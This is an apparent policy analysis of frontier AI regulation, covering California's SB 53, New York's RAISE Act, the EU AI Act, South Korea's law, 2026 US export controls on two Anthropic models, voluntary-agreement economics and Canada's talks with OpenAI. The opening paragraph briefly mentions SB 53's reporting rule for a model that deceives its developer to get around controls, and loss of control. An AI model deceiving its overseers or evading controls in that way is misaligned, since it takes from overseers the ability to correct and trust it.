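The other main duty is to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured no one, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 never required it to report the break-in.

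California requires more for unreleased models than the EU generally does. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. California also protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, and Steptoe notes that they can sue on their own behalf. Only the attorney general can act on any other breach.

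New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and it would have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The final version replaced much of the text with California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a company's first breach and from $30 million to $3 million for any after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

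New York's law still lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, write detailed rules. California's technology department can only recommend that legislators update the law's definitions. A regulator with rule-making power can respond to a new kind of model in months if the state gives it staff who understand the subject.

### South Korea

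The South Korean law covers more companies than the American ones but requires less of them. IAPP explains that the law applies to foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. Those without a local address must appoint a representative if they have total revenue of more than 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI revenue of more than 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in the country. This solves a basic problem for a host state by giving officials someone in Korea to whom they can send an order.

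The safety duties apply only to high-performance systems, which officials identify partly by the computing power used to train them. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. The safety duties therefore applied to no developer at first. That could change as models grow, and it is reasonable to have the rules ready in advance.

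Accounts differ slightly on what companies can be fined for. Asia News Network reported that officials would fine companies only for ignoring a corrective order. Cooley (2026) also lists failing to tell users about the use of AI and failing to appoint a representative as grounds. Either way, the maximum fine is 30 million won. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would hurt a large developer far more than any fine.

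### What a breach would cost a large developer

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

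California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The developer takes in that much revenue in about 13 minutes, and it would take 1,200 violations at the maximum rate to equal the European fine. New York's maximum for a later violation is $3 million, or less than 40 minutes of revenue. Korea's maximum equals about 17 seconds of revenue.

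Suppose the company in the earlier example, which gains $50 million by launching 20 days early, had promised 30 days of outside testing in its published framework. If the Commission treated the early launch as a breach and imposed the maximum fine, a chance of just over 4% of having to pay it would be enough to make launching early unprofitable on average. In California, the company would still come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to pay $1 million.

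How courts count violations could change the American result. If each missing day of testing were a separate violation, California could ask for $20 million, still less than the gain. New York could ask for $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other nineteen, or $58 million in total, which would exceed the gain. It is far from clear that a court would count this way, or that it would treat days two to twenty as later violations when no one had penalised the first.

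A company should also expect to pay less than the European maximum. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently, tell it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was only about 1% of the company's revenue. If the AI Office also imposed a quarter of its maximum, the hypothetical developer would pay $300 million, and the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were more than one in six.

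The gap between European and Californian fines is very large. A $1 million fine is a minor expense for this developer, but SB 53 may still work if companies care about their reputation, or if a proven violation helps the attorney general with a bigger case under older laws.

### From enactment to enforcement

All four laws took time to become enforceable, and legislators or officials softened several along the way. California's was the quickest, taking effect about three months after the governor signed it. New York's will take effect 18 months after the legislature passed it.

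The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extra time has a limited effect because developers replace their flagship models so often that few people will still be using the old ones.

Six days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards companies would need were unfinished. Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on time.

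The Omnibus expanded those powers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and clearer rights to carry out on-site inspections. The same amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the maker has taken reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal over Grok, and the maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus was therefore not simply deregulation, since it increased supervision of frontier developers while giving companies that use AI in hiring or lending more time.

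South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the ministry then deferred fines and most fact-finding investigations for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. A critic writing for IAPP quoted the ministry as aiming for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry's reason was to give companies time to prepare, which is sensible for small firms but less convincing for a developer with a million Korean users a day and a large legal department.

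### Attempts to override state laws

Another risk for American state laws is that the federal government may override them, most simply if Congress passes a law that replaces them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's warning about "50 discordant State" standards. The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws.

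A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To defeat SB 53 in court, the government would have to show that it conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate commerce too heavily or by forcing companies to speak. A conflict with a federal statute is hard to show while there is no federal frontier AI statute. The constitutional arguments are more serious but uncertain, and companies have a weak practical case against a law that mostly requires them to publish policies many already had.

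The order did not stop New York either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order, and signed the final amendments in March 2026 after the state senate backed them 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The threat may still have had an effect, since copying California's text left New York less exposed to the complaint that state rules are inconsistent. The administration continued to promote a single federal law to replace the state ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley alert, April 2026).

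### Enforcement so far

No authority seems to have fined an AI developer under any of these four laws. New York cannot yet do so, and South Korea has chosen to wait. The European Commission's powers are four months old, and its AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", reserving formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The office has opened confidential channels where employees, and companies that build on a model, can report violations. These channels may be its best chance of learning about a problem inside a laboratory.

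A first European fine under the AI Act could take years. The Commission opened an investigation of X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. It also used that law to open an investigation over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). At the time, its AI Act powers over general-purpose models had not begun.

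California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, but when the attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he claimed public nuisance and unfair competition instead. Older laws were more useful to him, perhaps partly because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly and its penalty is small. The frameworks and reports that SB 53 requires may still provide evidence for later cases, but so far the law's effect has been on what companies publish.

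### How an export law took two models offline

The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 were the fastest and harshest government action against an AI developer, but Congress did not write the statute behind them for AI services. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, and kept its other models available.

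*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that the day before the letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Outsiders do not know whether anyone independent checked the finding. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the weakness was minor and also present in other companies' models.

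The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Two features made it usable here:

- Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
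- Commerce can privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, without first publishing a rule. It has done this fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because these letters normally concern particular customers and this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people within it. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Rasser, citing a Harvard Law Review analysis, notes that a foreigner who sends a question to a model on American servers receives only the answer, not the software. It is hard to see how a law on technology exports covers a poem that Claude writes for a foreign visitor in New York. The law could more plausibly cover instructions for breaking into a power grid, but the order did not distinguish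 between these uses.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted. Such cases are difficult because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency actions. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then the two models had been offline for 18 days. Lifting the controls probably left the court with little to decide.

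Officials can reasonably reply that speed matters. If the safeguards had failed as badly as officials feared, criminals could have used the model to attack hospitals or banks while a regulator was still collecting evidence. None of the four AI laws would have worked as quickly. SB 53 gives California no power to halt a release, and the European process starts with discussions.

However, the order had no published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance, no required hearing and no smaller remedy, such as disabling only the models' hacking abilities. Such an order can also cost a developer nearly as much as the maximum European fine, without anyone having to prove that it broke a rule. If the invented developer with $40 billion in revenue earned half of it from two models, losing them for 18 days would cost it nearly $1 billion, minus whatever its customers spent on its other models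 instead.

Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers proportionate to the danger. The industry or the president could capture such an agency, but Rasser argues that the June episode was already a form of capture, since one company's unverified claim about another led the government to shut down the other's products. A statutory agency could still come under political influence, but it would have to follow a procedure that a court could review.

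## How the threat of legislation shapes what companies agree to

A law can affect a company before anyone passes it, because the company may offer a deal to avoid it. Economists modeled this in the 1990s, when many governments were signing agreements with polluters as an alternative to regulating them. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) set out the model that much of the later work builds on. In that model, the legislative threat depends on how likely the law is and how much it would cost the company.

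### What a threat is worth

In the model, a company and a regulator negotiate while a legislature waits in the background. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The company accepts a deal only if

*V* ≤ *p* × *S*

where *V* is what the deal would cost the company, *p* is the chance of a law if there is no deal, and *S* is what the law would cost the company. (In the earlier inequality about sanctions, *p* was the chance of paying a penalty and *S* was its size.)

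Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million. If the developer thinks the law has a 50% chance of passing, it will accept a deal costing up to $50 million. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it will accept one costing up to only $10 million, even though the danger and the proposed law are the same.

SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, explains that the regulator should refuse any deal that is worth less to the public than the value of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. A deal usually costs the company less than a law with the same effect because the company can choose its own methods, and this leaves room for agreement.

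Suppose the law would require a testing programme that is worth $400 million to the public and costs the developer $100 million, for a net benefit of $300 million. Under a deal, the same programme would cost the developer $80 million. The developer could also agree to do only part of it, which would reduce the costs and benefits proportionally. The table shows which deals both sides would accept.

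| Chance of a law | Least the regulator should accept | Most the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% of the programme | 13% |
| 50% | 47% | 63% |
| 80% | 75% | 100% |

Whatever the threat of legislation, some deal leaves both sides better off. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) reached the same result for a single company, and found that a stronger threat generally produces a stronger agreement. If the chance of a law is high enough, the deal may be as good as the ideal law.

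A regulator can therefore be right to sign a deal that achieves very little. If a law has a 10% chance of passing, a memorandum that secures a tenth of the testing the law would require is better than holding out. The same memorandum is a bad deal if the chance is 50%, and readers can't tell from its text alone which case applies.

Companies also have reasons to act that don't depend on a threat. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, also considered customers' goodwill, subsidies and legal liability. She found that the market works well when customers can judge a product's safety, but badly for "credence goods", whose safety they can't judge even after using them. Much of AI safety is like this. Users can notice a chatbot making things up, but they can't tell whether anyone tested its ability to help design a weapon. That leaves liability and the threat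 of regulation as incentives, and Segerson warns that the government must be ready to regulate if the voluntary approach fails.

### Why a company may sign and then stop

A signed deal can reduce the threat that produced it. Suppose a developer accepts a $40 million deal when there is a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million. Lawmakers then see the problem as solved and turn to something else, and the chance falls to 10%. If the developer has not yet spent the money, it is now comparing a cost of $40 million with an expected loss of $10 million.

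If a company breaks the agreement, lawmakers might threaten legislation again, but only if someone notices the breach, and they would then have to start over. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models this delay. He notes that almost all such agreements are non-binding, so the regulator's only punishment is to ask for a law later. A company that cares much less about future costs than present ones may therefore sign with no intention of complying, to postpone the law.

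Suppose any law prompted by a breach would come three years later, and the developer discounts future costs by 20% a year. The law's $100 million cost is then equivalent to about $58 million today. Even if the breach immediately raised the chance of a law back to 0.5, the expected cost would be $29 million, less than the $40 million cost of keeping the deal, so the developer would still gain by breaking it.

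A legislature can make its threat harder to withdraw by passing the law first and letting a negotiated text fill in the details, as the EU did with its Code of Practice. An enforceable undertaking works in a similar way.

### Where the model fits AI badly

Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed, but companies can lobby to reduce it or to weaken the law. In Glachant's model, a polluter does this through campaign contributions to legislators. Lobbying lowers the cost a company expects from the law, so the company will agree only to a weaker deal. But lobbying is expensive, and a company may accept a stricter deal to avoid it.

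It is not clear when a non-binding deal is better for society than a law. In 2004, Glachant found that if lobbying is effective, deals do better when companies discount the future heavily. In his later paper, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, he found that deals do better when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts heavily. The explanation for why companies may stop complying seems sound, but a government shouldn't base its choice of policy on these exact conditions.

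The model also assumes that a law is a burden, but an American AI developer might welcome a federal law that replaces state ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the federal duties cost a developer $100 million and the end of state rules saved it $60 million, *S* would be $40 million. A 50% chance of that law would support a deal that costs the developer $20 million. If the savings were larger than the costs, the developer would want the law, and the threat of it would not help get a deal.

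*S* also depends on enforcement. Fines as small as South Korea's would, by themselves, give a large developer almost no reason to make a deal, even if the law were certain to pass.

With several companies, each may hope that others will do enough to prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical factories, each emitting 10 units of pollution and making $100 in profit. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions if the factories don't manage it themselves:

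- If both cut to 8 units, each makes $96.
- If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 units and makes $84, while the other carries on as before and makes $100.
- If neither does, the tax leaves each with $64.

Each factory would rather do all the cleanup than face the tax, but would prefer that the other do it. So one cleans up, the other free-rides, and the industry still meets the target.

This is less reassuring for AI. One factory can make up for another by cutting its own pollution further, but a careful developer can't offset the risk from a careless one by testing its own models more thoroughly. If the worst developer stays out, the agreement may fail at its main purpose, however well the others behave.

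Finally, the model includes only the threat of a new law, but governments can also use powers they already have. For example, the threat of export controls probably influenced OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6. Officials could impose the controls within days, so OpenAI had little reason to discount the threat.

### The European carmakers' promise

Some scholars argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat (Segerson 2018, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*). European carmakers' promise to cut carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions failed despite such a threat, but the car industry differs from AI in many ways.

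In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average CO2 emissions of new cars sold in the EU to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The companies wanted to avoid EU legislation, according to *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), published by IEMA, a British body for environmental professionals.

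The promise was much better drafted than most AI pledges. The European Commission noted at the time that the association had set a clearly quantified objective, with a date and an official test procedure. The Commission also published yearly monitoring reports, but these often came late. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, complained in its briefing *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* (2006) that the 2004 data would appear some 20 months after the year ended.

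ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had promised to cut new cars' average CO2 emissions to 25% below the 1995 level by 2008. By 2003, emissions had fallen by almost 12%, when steady progress would have required about 15%. In 2008 the average new car emitted 153.5 grams per kilometre, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). That figure covers every manufacturer, but Zemo's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008* (2009) confirms that ACEA missed its own target by at least 10 grams. The industry had cut emissions by about 18% since 1995 instead of 25%, and some of that cut would probably have happened without the promise.

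The association had promised an average across all its members, which gave each company a reason to leave the work to others. The 2008 results look consistent with this. BMW cut its average by 10% that year, but nine of the fourteen large manufacturers in Transport & Environment's ranking cut theirs by 4% or less. The differences could also be because companies started from different positions and sold different kinds of car.

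The EU carried out its threat. According to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), it adopted binding targets because it was clear by 2006 that the carmakers would fail to meet their commitment. Regulation 443/2009, adopted in April 2009, set an average of 130 grams, which the EU phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram above it. Once the rules were fully in force, a company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 10 grams would owe €710 million. The regulation's recitals refer to the 1998 commitment (European Union, 2009), and the European Commission (2010) reported that the new targets had superseded it.

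Emissions fell faster as the law approached. In 2009 the average dropped by 5.1% to 145.7 grams, the largest fall in the series. Transport & Environment thought manufacturers had introduced fuel-saving technologies in 2008 in response to the coming regulation, but also to record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. The recession and government payments for scrapping old cars also pushed buyers towards smaller models. By 2013 the average was below 130 grams in official tests, two years early, although emissions on the road fell by much less.

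The threat was credible, but the penalties were slow to arrive. A carmaker that broke its 1998 promise faced no charge until 2012. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a euro due in 2012 was worth about 26 cents in 1998. The law was also more lenient than the carmakers might have feared. The EU had earlier aimed for 120 grams by 2012, but the regulation required only 130 from the cars themselves, left the rest to other measures, and gave manufacturers until 2015 to comply fully.

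Still, the numerical target was useful. Because the industry had promised to reach 140 grams, nobody could seriously dispute that it had missed the target, and advocates of a law could point to the failure. Governments that expect to need a law later have good reason to insist on a numerical target in the agreement.

### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it for violent activities, but had not told the police. The company said the account had not met its threshold for doing so, which required credible and imminent planning. It later found that she had opened a second account.

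Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to a meeting on 24 February and warned that they would legislate if the company did not quickly improve its safety protocols, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI sent Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, a letter of promises. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had heard the ministers' message "loud and clear".

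On 4 March Solomon held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that most of what Altman agreed to closely matched the letter, but Solomon announced some additions. The table lists the main promises.

| Promise | Where it was made | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A direct point of contact for Canadian police | Letter | The police |
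| Stronger criteria for reporting users to the police | Letter | Hard for anyone, as there is no target |
| Directing people in distress to local help | Letter | Anyone using ChatGPT in Canada |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Letter | OpenAI |
| A report on its systems for finding high-risk offenders | Call, according to Solomon | The minister and Canada's AI Safety Institute |
| A review of old cases under the new criteria | Call, according to Solomon | OpenAI, and the police if it refers any |

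OpenAI did not specifically confirm the last promise when BetaKit asked about it. One problem with promises made in a call is that the minister and the company can describe them differently. The last promise was probably the most valuable, because keeping it could identify dangerous people whom OpenAI had already decided not to report.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI has kept its word. They can test whether ChatGPT directs users to Canadian helplines, but otherwise they depend on what the police, the minister and the company choose to publish. The letter set no deadlines or penalties and offered no independent check.

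The letter came only 16 days after the shooting, and the threat of legislation probably helped. But the promises, such as providing a point of contact, required little of OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how seriously it took the threat. O'Leary (2026) also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its reporting criteria "several months ago", and that under the new criteria it would have referred the banned account to the police. Some of what OpenAI offered was therefore already under way, and the company had other reasons to act, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

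The deal also had drawbacks for chatbot users, who took no part in the talks. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that mandatory, lower thresholds for reporting chatbot conversations to the police could harm privacy, and compared them to asking Google to monitor emails. The commentator Amber Mac thought the comparison was inaccurate because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Geist's concern also applies to voluntary thresholds, since users lose the same privacy whether a company reports their messages under a statute or under its own policy.

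Despite the promises, the government introduced Bill C-34 in June, which would enact a Digital Safety Act and create a Digital Safety Commission. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported that the bill includes measures to reduce the risk of chatbots communicating harmful content, and protocols for intervening in crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Safety advocates said the bill needed more work.

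Unlike the deal with OpenAI, the bill has been reviewed for its possible effects on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October, covers how the bill could affect rights including freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches. At that point, the department still listed C-34 as proposed legislation, so it did not yet bind anyone.

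Canada's ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not act, then introduced a bill after the company had made promises. Companies may conclude that a deal with Canada does not prevent a law, and be less willing to offer a deal next time. However, Solomon had not agreed to drop legislation. He said after the call that the government was still considering stronger protections, and it was already working on an online harms law because an earlier bill had never passed. A law could also cover other chatbot companies, which had promised nothing. Canada got a few quick changes from one company and could still bind all of them, which is probably the best a government can do with a threat like this.

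### The American bill that one senator blocked

American lawmakers find it harder to make a credible threat, because a bill usually needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported that there was no consensus on AI and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

On 29 September, the same day that Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make safety reviews mandatory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) set out its main terms:

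- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

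Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting to it. He said it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. The concern about haste is reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored it, asked whether companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history would voluntarily put safety before the value of those sales.

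Cruz's objection was weak evidence about whether a law would eventually pass. Warner had used unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Under the ordinary process, a bill can pass over objections, although it usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Cruz said he was still working on a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

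The day's events also partly test whether a voluntary deal makes a law less likely. Asked about legislation after the White House meeting, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, did not commit to any and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews, which is close to what the model would predict. But Senate negotiations had stalled before anyone signed, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The Joint Commitment probably gave opponents of a law a better argument without changing the immediate outcome. Its text acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

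The November elections made a law more likely. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027, when Cruz will lose the committee chair. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house. Democrats will also need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate.

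This may not yet be enough to get much from a developer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bill like Warner's has a 70% chance in the House, then a 40% chance in the Senate, and then a 30% chance of getting past the president, for an overall chance of about 8%. In the earlier example, launching a model 20 days early was worth $50 million, or $2.5 million a day. At that rate, a 45-day wait would cost $112.5 million per launch, or less if the developer could do other work during the wait or if rivals also had to wait. An 8% chance of that law would persuade the developer to wait voluntarily for at most a little under four days.

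If the chance rose to 50%, the same developer would accept a wait of more than three weeks. An accident could raise the chance to that level much faster than an election could. Schatz told reporters in September that if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the vote, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it.

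## How companies avoid an obligation by leaving, withholding or moving

In the bargaining model, a company that turns down a deal is bound by whatever law follows. In practice, it may also be able to avoid the law by changing where it operates, what it offers there or whether it releases a model.

### Leaving a market or withholding a product

A company leaves a market when it stops serving a country's users altogether. The best-known threat to leave over AI rules came from OpenAI. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's Code of Practice.

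A few weeks earlier, at the end of March 2023, OpenAI had cut off ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding a fuller privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. The authority had demanded changes of this kind under a law already in force, so OpenAI gained little except time by leaving.

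Withholding is milder than leaving, because the company stays but leaves out a model or feature. In July 2024 Meta decided not to offer the EU its multimodal Llama model, which handles text, images, audio and video, although it was releasing the model under an open licence elsewhere (Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*).

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the best count of late and withheld releases. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% came out in the EU later than in the US or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Europeans seldom missed the best model. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app arrived 71 days late, though developers could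 use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the start.

The researchers tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. The main cause was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but its duties for these models had applied for only ten months and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Others have blamed the Act more readily, including the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), which listed it as the law cited for OpenAI's European delays. Companies would often rather blame a regulator than admit that a product wasn't ready, so 56 may be too high.

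Euronews (2026) reported that companies increasingly cite EU rules when products arrive late. Yet the study found that model delays had become rarer, with none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Both could be true, because the study does not count features such as those Apple has held back from European phones.

None of the four AI laws requires a company to sell anything, so legislation is poorly suited to preventing companies from withholding products. Talks with regulators can work better because they can resolve a specific doubt before a launch. The researchers think that European regulators' clarifications of data protection law may partly explain why delays fell.

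### When leaving pays

A company stays in a market if

*M* > *C* + *K*

where *M* is its profit there, *C* is the cost of complying with the rule, and *K* is the expected cost of other states copying the rule because the company accepted it.

Suppose a developer makes $40 million a year in a small country, and a new testing rule would cost it $10 million a year. Considering that country alone, it should stay and keep $30 million. But suppose 25 similar countries are watching, the same rule would cost $10 million a year in each, and the company's compliance would raise each country's chance of copying the rule by 20 percentage points. The expected cost of copying is then 25 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $50 million a year. Staying would cost $60 million a year in total, more than the $40 million the company makes there, so it leaves.

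*K* should include only copying by other governments that the company's decision causes. If the other 25 countries would pass the law anyway, leaving the first one saves nothing. Governments do copy each other, as New York did when it replaced much of its AI bill with California's text. Fear of setting a precedent may partly explain why Meta blocked news in Canada rather than pay publishers there.

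A stricter rule also costs the company more when others copy it. In the example, *K* is always five times *C*, so the company will accept a rule costing at most about $6.7 million, a sixth of what it earns in the country.

A government can get a company to accept a more expensive obligation by keeping the deal confidential. If other governments hear little about the terms, the company's compliance might raise each one's chance of copying them by only 4 percentage points. *K* then equals *C*, and the company would accept obligations costing up to $20 million, three times as much. A legislature can't keep its terms confidential because it has to publish its statutes. The table compares a $10 million obligation under three arrangements, including one in which 21 of the 26 countries act together.

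| Arrangement | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Expected cost of copying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rule in one country | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million | Company leaves |
| Confidential deal with one country | $40 million | $10 million | $10 million | Company stays |
| Same public rule in 21 countries | $840 million | $210 million | $10 million | Company stays |

If a deal is secret, nobody outside the two parties can check whether the company keeps its word, as with the unpublished American testing framework, and a minister can describe a weak deal as a strong one. The other 25 countries also lose a precedent they might have used. If the text leaks, those countries can ask for the same terms, and the company may want to leave after all. A government could make compliance easier to check by letting an auditor or a parliamentary committee read the deal in private.

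Officials can't observe *M* or *K*, and a company threatening to leave has an incentive to understate the first and overstate the second. But leaving also gives rivals an opening. LaCasse reported that in May 2026, while the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own model for finding software vulnerabilities. A government with several suppliers has less reason to worry when one threatens to leave.

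### Moving and restructuring

A company can change which authority supervises it without giving up its users. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. EU data protection law gives the leading role to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment, so Ireland's authority took on that role. Italy's authority, which had forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over earlier conduct and sent the file to its Irish counterpart. OpenAI may have just wanted one regulator instead of many, but a company that can choose its regulator can choose a lenient one. The AI Act prevents this for general-purpose models by giving the European Commission sole charge of them.

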